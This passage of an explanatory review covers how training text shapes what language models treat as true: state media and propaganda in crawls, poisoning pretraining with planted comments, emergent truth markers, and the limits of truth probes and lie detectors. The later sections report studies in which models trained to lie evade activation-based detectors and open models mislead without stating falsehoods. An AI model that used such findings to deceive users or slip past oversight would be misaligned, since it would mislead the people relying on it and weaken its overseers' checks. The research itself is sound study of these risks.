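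Li and colleagues think that models learn to favour styles whose claims usually agree with the rest of the text. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers and added unattributed biographies of some of the people. When the unattributed biographies supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference. When they supported one group nine times out of ten, the model also favoured that group's claims about other people. Similarly, models in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment learned to discount an unreliable tag.

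The same method could reverse the preference for newspaper style. When the additional biographies in the training text mostly agreed with the novel-style versions, the model favoured novel style over newspaper style. Formality therefore seems to act as a sign of agreement with other documents, so a model can favour a false claim because it is written like journalism. Li and colleagues studied this only in finetuning and did not test whether the preference first arises this way in pretraining.

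Slocum and colleagues, who implanted false facts in language models, found that style had a smaller effect. Making the people and institutions in their documents seem more or less credible had no strong effect on belief, although replacing technical language with everyday language weakened it somewhat. Repeating the claim clearly and consistently across documents mattered more. One likely reason for the difference is that their documents all supported the same claim, so the model had no conflicting claims to choose between on the basis of style.

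### Common misconceptions and larger models

A misconception can be frequent, consistent and well written at once. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions about misconceptions in areas such as health, law and politics. The best model tested answered 58% of them truthfully, while people answered 94% truthfully. The largest models were generally the least truthful, even though larger models usually do better at other language tasks.

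Lin and colleagues' explanation is that a model that is better at predicting web text is also better at reproducing the popular errors in that text. The larger models may still have encoded some of the right answers, as Andreas's "Professor Smith" prompt suggested.

The result is now mostly of historical interest because the models tested were GPT-3 and others from its time or earlier. Lin and colleagues predicted that training with goals other than imitation would improve truthfulness more than making models larger would, and post-training of this kind has since become standard for chat assistants. *ConflictScore* (2026), a paper on how models handle conflicting evidence, reports a score of about 85 on TruthfulQA for gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI.

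That score isn't directly comparable with the 58% from 2021, because the newer model had been through post-training and revised its answers using retrieved documents. The questions have also been public for years, so they may have entered its training data. Researchers would need to test recent base models of different sizes on misconceptions that aren't in a published benchmark to find out whether the old trend with size still exists.

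### State media and the language of the question

Misconceptions usually spread without coordination, but governments can have many outlets publish the same text, which produces the kind of copying that misled the agreement method. The most detailed study of how this affects language models is *State media control influences large language models* by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026). They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection, for long passages shared with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected.

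They found such passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia in the collection. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of this text no longer had the web address that might have identified its source.

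Waight and colleagues then tested whether such text changes a model. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained little Chinese, on one of three collections: scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar events, or general Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answers nearly 80% of the time. The other collections had smaller effects. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it was a democracy and not an autocracy.

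For commercial models, whose training data is secret, the researchers compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human judges, who saw both answers in the same language, found GPT-3.5's answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. Larger models showed a bigger gap. When another language model was the judge, it rated the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o.

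The mixture rule predicts a gap like this, because a question in Chinese makes Chinese-language sources more likely. But the gap would also appear if ordinary people writing in Chinese had a more favorable view of China's government. The experiment with Llama 2 makes this difference in opinion less likely to be the whole explanation, because scripted news had a stronger effect than general Chinese text.

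Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. The less free a country's press was, the more favourably models tended to describe its government in the local language relative to English. This is a correlation, and the countries differ in many other ways. The main tests used models that are now old, though the researchers report replicating the memorisation test and both language comparisons on the newest models at publication. They measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were false, and a favourable answer can be accurate.

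State media makes up a small share of English web text but a larger share of the text in some other languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that it supplied between 0.19% and about 0.6% of the pages in English crawls from 2013 to 2025. It supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. These figures count independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media.

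Within English state media, the share of pages from outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the increase came in late 2024, when many independent publishers blocked web crawlers. These figures apply each outlet's 2025 classification to every year; with the 2022 classification, the share rises from 33% to 82%. Accurate publishers can change the balance of sources by withholding their text, even if no one publishes more propaganda.

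### Sites that may be written for machines

Some propaganda may be aimed at language models. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, calls the suspected tactic "LLM grooming". Its researchers write only of a "potential intent" to influence chatbots in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, although the article's title presents that intent as fact.

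Estimates of the network's success vary widely. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. The University of Technology Sydney (2025) reports that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites.

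Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to "data voids", subjects on which little reliable text exists. There may be no accurate page about an obscure invented event, so the choice of questions could explain much of the difference between the two audits. Because chatbots can also search the web when they answer, neither audit shows how much of the effect came from training.

Controlled experiments show that planted text can influence training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated adding comments to other people's web pages and estimated that a small share would survive developers' filters. They then trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing small amounts of comments that favoured one company over a rival, and the models came to favour that company too. Later training as an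 assistant weakened the effect, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

Developers can also try to remove propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports filtering Russian-language text by topic. One reason it gives is that Russian law punishes people for publicly contradicting the state on subjects such as LGBT rights. Agreement among Russian documents on those subjects is therefore poor evidence of what Russian writers believe, and even poorer evidence of what is true.

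Blocking known propaganda sites would not be enough to keep propaganda out of training text. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained readers labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages according to whether they supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the pages that supported one, because many were on mainstream sites. Language models that classified pages by their content did better, but smaller ones often flagged pages that discussed a narrative without endorsing it. A filter with that fault would also remove articles that debunk propaganda, and a model needs such articles to learn that the claims are false.

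## How predicting text can produce an internal marker of truth

A page that contains one false claim may well contain others, while a careful reference work is right about most things. If so, a model can predict the rest of a page better by distinguishing between these kinds of page. Two hypotheses use this idea to explain how a model could develop an internal marker that separates true statements from false ones, even though they aren't labelled in its training text.

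Joshi and colleagues propose the persona hypothesis. No source is right about everything, so a model can't learn what is true in general by following one source. But sources that are truthful about different subjects may share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. They call a cluster of such sources a truthful persona. They hypothesize that a model infers from the context whether a text comes from a truthful persona, represents this in its activations and continues the text accordingly. They also hypothesize that a model can do this only if the truthful sources in its training text share features.

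*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which makes the weaker assumption that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who has just read that the moon landing was a hoax has more reason to expect a claim that the Earth is flat, whatever the writer's style. A model could summarise the document so far in a single bit, which is 1 if the document seems true and 0 if it seems false.

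### Whether false statements cluster

As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues used *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that labels each event mentioned in a document by whether it happened. From its training portion, they kept the 71,274 events that had a definite label, which came from 2,913 documents. Of these events, 2.09% were certainly false, meaning they definitely did not happen. If such events were spread independently across documents, two events from the same document would both be certainly false with probability 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual probability was 0.0009, about twice as high.

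False events probably do cluster within documents, but only weakly. If one event in a document is certainly false, the chance that another is too rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%. On these figures, knowing the label of one event lowers the average loss on predicting the label of another by about 0.0002, from 0.10. If the events in each document were either all false or all true, the loss would fall by the full 0.10.

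A bigger problem is that these labels don't identify false statements. The annotators judged each event only from the text, without outside knowledge. In "the rebels never reached the capital", they would label the rebels' arrival certainly false, although the sentence may be true. If a writer lied that an event took place, they would label the event certainly true. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe the documents as news articles, but according to *MAVEN* (2020), which introduced the collection, they are the opening sections of English Wikipedia articles.

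The figures probably show that mentions of events that never happened cluster by topic, since an article about a failed coup will include several. They provide almost no evidence about whether false assertions cluster. That hypothesis is still plausible, because conspiracy sites and careless writers exist, but testing it would require web pages whose claims someone had checked against other sources.

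### What the truth bit is worth

Ravfogel and colleagues also calculated how much a model would gain from the bit if false statements clustered perfectly. In their artificial corpus, every document makes two claims. It names a subject *x*, such as the capital of Australia, and gives an answer *y*. It then names a second subject *x*′, such as the capital of Turkey, and gives an answer *y*′. With probability *ρ* the document is true and both answers are correct. Otherwise the document is false, and each answer is a random choice from *A* possible answers.

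Consider a predictor that has memorised all the correct answers and has to predict *y*′. If it makes no use of the truth bit, it should give the correct answer a probability of *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*A* and each wrong answer (1 − *ρ*)/*A*. When *A* is very large, the first of these is close to *ρ*, and the average loss is close to

−*ρ* ln *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) ln(1 − *ρ*) + (1 − *ρ*) ln *A*.

A predictor that has the bit can give the correct answer a probability of 1 in true documents, for a loss of 0. In false documents all *A* answers are equally likely, so its loss is ln *A*. Its average loss is therefore (1 − *ρ*) ln *A*. Subtracting this from the first predictor's loss leaves

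−*ρ* ln *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) ln(1 − *ρ*),

which is called the binary entropy of *ρ*.

The gain is largest, at about 0.69, when half the documents are true. When 99% are true it is only 0.056, and most of that comes from the one document in a hundred that is false. In that document, the predictor without the bit still assigns probability 0.99 to the memorised answer, so its loss is higher by −ln 0.01, or about 4.6.

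The bit never appears in the text, but the first claim nearly always reveals it, because a wrong answer can occur only in a false document and a random answer is correct with probability only 1/*A*.

### How a one-layer network computes the bit

A predictor can recover the bit by comparing the stated answer with the one it has memorised. To see how a network might do this, Ravfogel and colleagues studied a very small one. It has a single attention layer, which averages information from the tokens so far, followed by normalisation, which rescales the list of activations to a fixed length (length here means the square root of the sum of the squared entries).

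In the simplest version, each subject and answer has two entries in the list. One records that the word has occurred, and the other, its output entry, raises its probability as the next token. During training, the network learned to make two adjustments for each word. A subject raises the output entry for its memorised answer and lowers the entry that records the subject. An answer raises the entry that records the subject it belongs to and lowers its own output entry. The table shows the result for a true claim and a false one if every adjustment has size 1.

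| Entry | "Capital of Australia: Canberra" | "Capital of Australia: Ottawa" |
|---|---|---|
| Australia has occurred | −1 + 1 = 0 | −1 |
| Canada has occurred | 0 | +1 |
| Canberra comes next | +1 − 1 = 0 | +1 |
| Ottawa comes next | 0 | −1 |

The adjustments cancel when the stated answer matches the memorised one. Otherwise, four of them remain and increase the list's length. The second subject, the capital of Turkey, then raises the output entry for Ankara by the same amount in both cases. But normalisation divides every entry by the list's length, so Ankara's entry is smaller after the false claim, and the network predicts Ankara with less confidence.

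For example, suppose there are 20 subjects and each adjustment has size 10 before the attention layer averages over the three tokens. (The size is invented, and the example leaves out adjustments that depend only on a token's position.) The list's length is about 4.2 after the true claim and 7.9 after the false one, and the probability of Ankara falls from 0.97 to 0.36. After the false claim, Canberra also gets 0.36 as the capital of Turkey, because nothing has cancelled its raised entry. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that this kind of tie always occurs in their idealised network. The network correctly becomes less confident, but the ideal prediction for a false document would spread the probability evenly.

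Normalisation also makes the bit readable by a linear probe. Before normalisation, the list is a sum of separate contributions from the subject and the answer, so adding the lists for "Australia: Canberra" and "Canada: Ottawa" gives the same total as adding those for "Australia: Ottawa" and "Canada: Canberra". A linear probe therefore gives the two true claims the same total score as the two false ones, and can't put both true claims above a threshold and both false ones below it. After normalisation, an entry that was the same in every document, such as the one marking a token's position, is larger for true claims because their lists had smaller norms. A probe can separate true claims from false ones using that entry alone.

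### Memorisation first, the marker later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the weights of a network of this kind, using 512 subjects, 512 answers and documents that were true 99% of the time. Within 1,000 batches of 128 documents, the network had memorised the answers and gave them a probability near 1 in both true and false documents. A linear probe began to separate true claims from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million documents. This change was abrupt, and at about the same time the network began to give the memorised answer a lower probability in false documents.

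The order makes sense, because a network can't compare a claim with an answer it hasn't memorised. The long delay fits the small gain of 0.056. The marker appeared even later when 99.9% of the documents were true, and it didn't appear when all of them were true, because the network learned to ignore the first claim, which gave it no useful information. A simpler version with fixed attention couldn't ignore that claim, and it developed the marker even when every document was true.

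The same sequence occurred in small transformers with more of the usual components. The researchers trained these networks on pairs of short English sentences that were either both true or both false. Each network learned only one kind of fact, such as where people worked, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network would develop one marker for all kinds of fact or a separate one for each.

False context also affects pretrained models. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama-3-8B complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct language was 4.55 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. The researchers then subtracted the model's average activations for false sentences from its average activations for true ones, and added three times the result to the activations in one layer. This tended to make the correct language more probable, even after false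 sentences.

The hypothesis predicts the drop after false sentences, but the drop isn't strong evidence that falsehoods cluster on the web. A prompt that repeatedly pairs people with the wrong language also sets up a pattern, and a model good at continuing patterns might follow it even if its training text included no conspiracy sites.

Ravfogel and colleagues used published checkpoints (copies saved during training) of Pythia-6.9B, another open model, to find out when the effects appear. They compared the model's predictions after statements that were all true with those after statements that were all false. They also trained a probe to tell the two contexts apart, scoring it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

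| Training step | Correct answer is the model's top choice (%) | Extra uncertainty after false context | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 43.5 | 0.217 | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 65.5 | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2 | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5 | 0.518 | 0.83 |

The two phases overlap here, since the probe improves while the model is still learning facts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. They found no evidence that normalisation produces the marker in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. The one-layer network is therefore one example of how prediction can produce such a marker, and large models probably develop it in other ways as well.

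### Evidence for truthful personas

Joshi and colleagues tested the first part of their hypothesis on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, using the misconception questions in TruthfulQA. They trained a linear probe to predict, from the model's activations on each question, whether the model would answer truthfully. The probe did best in the seventeenth layer, where its F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 65%. It did no better than chance on the opening instruction, which was the same every time, and improved as the model read more of the question.

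These predictions reached about 70% accuracy. Alpaca answered only 39% of test questions truthfully, so always predicting an untruthful answer would be right about 61% of the time, and the probe improved on that by only about nine percentage points. It beat chance in five of the six largest categories of question, so it wasn't relying only on the topic. But many TruthfulQA questions assume something false, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly detect this. A model could recognise a misleading question without inferring anything about who is speaking.

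In the second experiment, the researchers finetuned Alpaca on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. The training answers contained no facts that would help with the test questions. The researchers finetuned once on truthful answers and once on untruthful ones, and also on two ordinary question-answering datasets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. They also tested the models on questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, BIG-bench. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers.

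| Finetuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, researchers' judgement | BIG-bench misconceptions, researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Practice at answering questions can't explain the improvement on TruthfulQA, because finetuning on the two ordinary datasets didn't help. Truthfulness also improved on whole categories the researchers had left out of the finetuning. Finetuning on a fifth of the TruthfulQA questions worked as well as using four fifths, which suggests that it mostly brought out something the model already had.

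The model may still have learned a habit that suits TruthfulQA, such as answering "no", which is often correct there. On BIG-bench, the rise from 54.2% to 59.4% is well within the margin of error of about 10 points, while the fall to 30.7% is well outside it. So outside TruthfulQA, the evidence in this experiment that untruthfulness spreads across topics is clearer than the evidence that truthfulness does.

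The third experiment, with the small transformers trained on arithmetic, tests the second part of the hypothesis. When a new source had been truthful, the networks gave truthful answers for it on an operator it had not used, but only if the training text contained a group of truthful sources. When every training source was right about only two of the four operators, the networks gave untruthful answers on the fourth operator even for a new source that had been right about the other three. They followed the most similar training source, which was right about two of those three operators but wrong about the fourth.

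Joshi and colleagues also used probes to test whether such a network calculates only the answer that suits the source. Just before the network answered, they tried to read from its activations the first digit on which the true and false answers differed. Depending on the source, a probe could read the true answer's digit 92 to 100% of the time and the false answer's digit 79 to 96%. For answers to an unrelated operation, the figures were only about 46% and 25%. The network seems to compute both answers and then choose between them according to the source. If large models do the same, truthful finetuning would only need to change the choice, which would explain why so few examples were enough. Joshi and colleagues did not test this in larger models.

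### From the marker to truth

In the one-layer network, a "true" claim is one that matches the answer most documents give. If 99% of documents named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the network would memorise Sydney. A document that named Canberra would then leave the same unmatched adjustments as a false claim, and the network would become less confident about the rest of that document. The marker measures agreement with what the network has memorised, so it can't correct a myth the network has memorised as fact.

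The artificial corpus also makes all its false answers random, whereas people who are wrong often agree with one another. Suppose the false documents come from one camp that gives the same wrong answer about each subject. A predictor without the truth bit assigns probability *ρ* to the correct answer and 1 − *ρ* to the camp's answer, so its average loss is the binary entropy of *ρ*. With the bit, it always predicts the answer the document gives, and its loss is 0. The bit therefore reduces the loss by as much as before, but it now selects one of two answers instead of lowering the network's confidence.

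If the two camps in this second corpus are the same size, nothing in the text shows which one is truthful. The same is true of the first two types of author in Andreas's encyclopedia. Krestnikov's networks likewise showed no preference for correct mathematics over a single consistent false rule. With several coherent camps, a network could predict text better by developing a marker for each.

In real text, records such as football scores could favour the truthful camp, but a model might instead favour the largest camp or the one that writes most formally. Joshi and colleagues found evidence that models can group truthful sources by some set of features, but they don't know which features these are or whether the features have much to do with truth. They also mention that a marker could come from fact-checking sites, which label some claims as true or false.

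A small change to Ravfogel and colleagues' corpus would help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could include both random errors and errors that a group of sources makes consistently, then train a probe on only the correct claims and the random errors. If the probe classified the group's false claims as correct, the marker would track something like familiarity, which those claims share with true ones.

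In large models, an apparent marker of what is true could instead be a marker of what sounds true, since the two usually coincide. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, using checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model. Their prompts contained obvious examples labelled true or false, such as the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Judging by what is true and judging by what sounds true both fit the examples, but they give opposite answers on the test.

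During pretraining, the model repeatedly switched between following what is true and what sounds true, so further training did not steadily improve its ability to distinguish them. The switches could be sudden. In a similar test, where the answers to the example sums happened to count upwards, the 32-billion-parameter version solved 81% of new sums after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tasks stayed stable.

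Wen and colleagues measured the probabilities of answers rather than probing activations, so the model might have kept a marker of truth even at checkpoints where the marker had little influence on its answers. Another of their tests makes this plausible. Given about a hundred unremarkable facts about Hitler's life, the same model could name him about 90% of the time at checkpoints from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on further questions about him, such as the name of his doctor, varied between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. Probing the same checkpoints for truth would show whether the marker disappears or the model only stops using it.

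## What truth probes detect

To run that test, researchers would need a probe that detects truth rather than something that usually accompanies it. Suppose a linear probe gives "The capital of Australia is Canberra" a high score and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" a low one. The probe may be detecting the model's own representation of which sentence is true, or it may be detecting another property of the Canberra sentence, which also agrees with most text on the subject, matches what a knowledgeable assistant would answer, contains more probable words and fits the earlier part of the prompt. The table gives an experiment that would distinguish each of these other properties from truth.

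| What the probe might detect | An experiment that would tell it from truth |
|---|---|
| What most text says | Train the probe on settled facts, then test it on common misconceptions and little-known truths |
| What the present speaker would say | Have the model answer as someone who makes known mistakes, and probe it while it answers |
| How likely or familiar the sentence is | Test the probe on false sentences with probable words, such as "Paris is not in France", and true ones with improbable words |
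| Whether the sentence fits the context | Test the same sentences before and after a conversation that treats the false ones as true |

These are serious possibilities. In Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer network, the marker recorded agreement with memorised answers. Dies and colleagues found that familiarity affects where fictional statements fall relative to true ones.

### Likely sentences and negated ones

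A year before they proposed their standards for belief, Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined a published method that had looked successful. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), they trained small neural networks, instead of linear probes, on the activations of LLaMA 30b, a base model, for statements labelled true or false about subjects such as animals, companies and chemical elements. They tested each probe on a subject missing from its training data. The probes were right 81 to 83% of the time on scientific facts.

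They then negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on the negated scientific facts fell to between 37% and 41%. Across these and negated statements about companies, five of the six probes did worse than chance.

A probe that had learned nothing would be right about half the time. One that ignored the word "not" would be wrong about a negated fact whenever it was right about the original, so its accuracy on negated facts would be about 18%. The real probes' accuracy fell between these two figures, which suggests that they partly detected how closely the things named in a statement, such as the earth and the sun, are associated. Adding the original scientific facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts to only 53 to 60%.

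Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used negation to separate truth from likelihood. They tested three LLaMA-2 base models on simple statements about the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. For the Spanish translations, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.95, but for their negations it was −0.89.

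As a further control, they trained a probe on text that made no factual claims, to distinguish passages ending in the most likely token from passages ending in the hundredth most likely. This probe did worse than chance on the datasets where true statements were improbable. But in the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified over 95% of the Spanish translations. So these probes can't be detecting likelihood alone.

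In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" was opposite to the direction for "*x* is smaller than *y*". In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions were the same. A probe on a small model may therefore detect something narrower than truth, even when the same method works on a larger model.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use what the probes detect. They swapped activations between a prompt that places Toronto in Canada and one that places Chicago there, and found that activations around the end of the statement affect whether the model labels it true. They then subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones, and added or subtracted the difference at those positions while the model labelled Spanish translations true or false. In the table, 0 means no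 effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse.

| Text used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely endings | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

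Intervening with a direction found from statements about cities almost completely reversed the true/false labels on translations. But the likelihood direction also had a large effect, probably because true translations are nearly always the likely ones. The interventions show that the models use these directions, but the evidence that the truth directions don't just track likelihood comes mainly from the transfer tests. Repeating the interventions on negated translations would also test whether likelihood explains the effect.

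The statements had no speaker or story, so these experiments don't address the speaker's answer or the context. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they can't separate truth from common belief, because they used only uncontroversial statements.

### Consistency without labels

All of these probes learned from human-supplied labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without labels by using its logical structure. If "Cats are mammals" is true, its negation must be false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

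It starts by writing each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and collecting the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word is there. A linear probe then gives the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, and training lowers the average over all questions of

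[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when the lower probability is zero, which prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested six models, none of them a chat assistant. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the test tasks, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for bias towards particular answers, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers chose the end that gave the higher accuracy. The agreement method has the same ambiguity.

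"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also tested CCS with wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. These lowered the accuracy of answers from UnifiedQA, a model finetuned to answer questions, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS was therefore not just detecting the answer UnifiedQA was about to give. Most of the other models answered just as accurately with the misleading prompt, so they couldn't be used for the same test.

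Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loss has no special connection to truth. Let *h* be any yes-or-no property of a question, coded as 1 or 0, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found truth, although the proof doesn't show that a linear probe could compute *h* from the activations or that training would find it.

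In their experiments, they added "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half, then used CCS to classify the reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy fell to chance for Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters, and many of the probes instead identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt described an expert called Alice and gave her opinion of each review, the probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model showed a similarly clear pattern only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

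Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might only have detected whether Alice's word, "positive" or "negative", matched the answer being tested. A subtler experiment avoids this problem by leaving Alice's answer to the tested question out of the prompt. In it, Alice classified texts by topic and always misclassified those about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answers on companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right topic.

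A better consistency test would probably not remove the problem, because the beliefs of a character, a political group or a culture can also form a consistent set. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent many of these sets, since they help predict text from the internet. Consistency alone can't identify whose beliefs are right. Probes trained with labels worked well in all of their experiments, but those labels reflect what people think is true, which could differ from what the model has stored.

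### When a probe and an answer disagree

If a probe says "no" and the model answers "yes", it is tempting to conclude that the model knows the truth and is lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined such disagreements in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two base models, and found that they usually have a duller explanation. They sorted them into three kinds:

- In confabulation, the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe is unsure.
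- In heterogeneity, the probe and the model's answers are each better on different questions.
- In "deception", which the researchers use without implying any intention, the probe is confidently right and the answer confidently wrong.

The probes were more accurate than the model's answers on all three datasets, but for GPT-J the advantage ranged from less than 1 percentage point to more than 20. Only the dataset with the largest gap contained many cases of "deception". The model's answers there were right only 50.4% of the time, about chance, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably change the results. On the other two datasets, most disagreements occurred where the probe or the answer was uncertain. Averaging the probe's prediction with the model's answer was often more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that the probe had not captured everything the model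 uses to answer.

Training on labelled data also gave the probe an advantage. When the researchers finetuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, the model's answers were more accurate than the probe's on two of the three datasets. So a probe's higher accuracy is not by itself evidence of hidden knowledge, and this study doesn't exclude any of the four rival explanations.

Uncertainty is a problem for any probe that must classify every sentence as true or false, even sentences about which the model has no information. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing methods rest on three flawed assumptions. They propose a probe that has more than two classes and uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique for controlling how often a classifier is wrong.

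To test whether a probe follows the truth or the speaker, researchers can deliberately make the two disagree. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, finetuned base models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on twelve kinds of question. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a false rule when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob accepts a sum when its first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 23 + 41 = 74. He also takes the largest city in a region to be its capital, the same mistake as thinking Sydney is the capital of Australia.

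The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's questions, where the model's answer matches the truth, and tested them on Bob's, where the two often differ. They used a scale on which a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scores 0% and one trained to detect the truth in Alice's contexts scores 100%. The best method scored 89%, or 75% when trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones.

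These results are good evidence that a probe can detect something other than the present speaker's answer, but they depend on the layer probed. Probes on the middle layers usually still tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answers. This would make sense if the network first works out the correct answer and then converts it into Bob's.

Probes trained on Bob's answers also worked in Alice's contexts, without simply following the model's output there. So the network may represent Bob's answer even when it doesn't output it, much as Joshi and colleagues' small transformers computed both a true and a false answer. If so, the labels determine which answer a probe finds. CCS, which uses no labels, scored 54% on the harder test. When trained on all the questions, as its inventors intended, it scored only 15%.

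The finetuning may have made the separation unusually easy. It taught the model correct and incorrect answers to the same kinds of question and attached a name to each, whereas careless writing on the web doesn't come with matching corrections. Bob's mistakes also follow simple rules, which a model can learn without aiming to mislead anyone.

Recent work on lying is less encouraging. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models prompted to lie, and all four did better on more capable models. It then tested 13 models trained to lie. Cooney had first checked what these models believed by reading the reasoning they wrote before answering. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities became much less accurate. A judge that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, partly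 because the checks favoured models whose beliefs appear in that reasoning.

One possible reason for the contrast with Bob is that Mallen and colleagues tested each probe on the same model and kind of question they had trained it on. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models can reliably mislead without stating anything false. An estate agent could do the same by answering a question about Australia's capital with "Most of my buyers want to be in Sydney". A probe would be right to classify this sentence as true, even though it falsely implies that Sydney is the capital.

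### Role-play and long conversations

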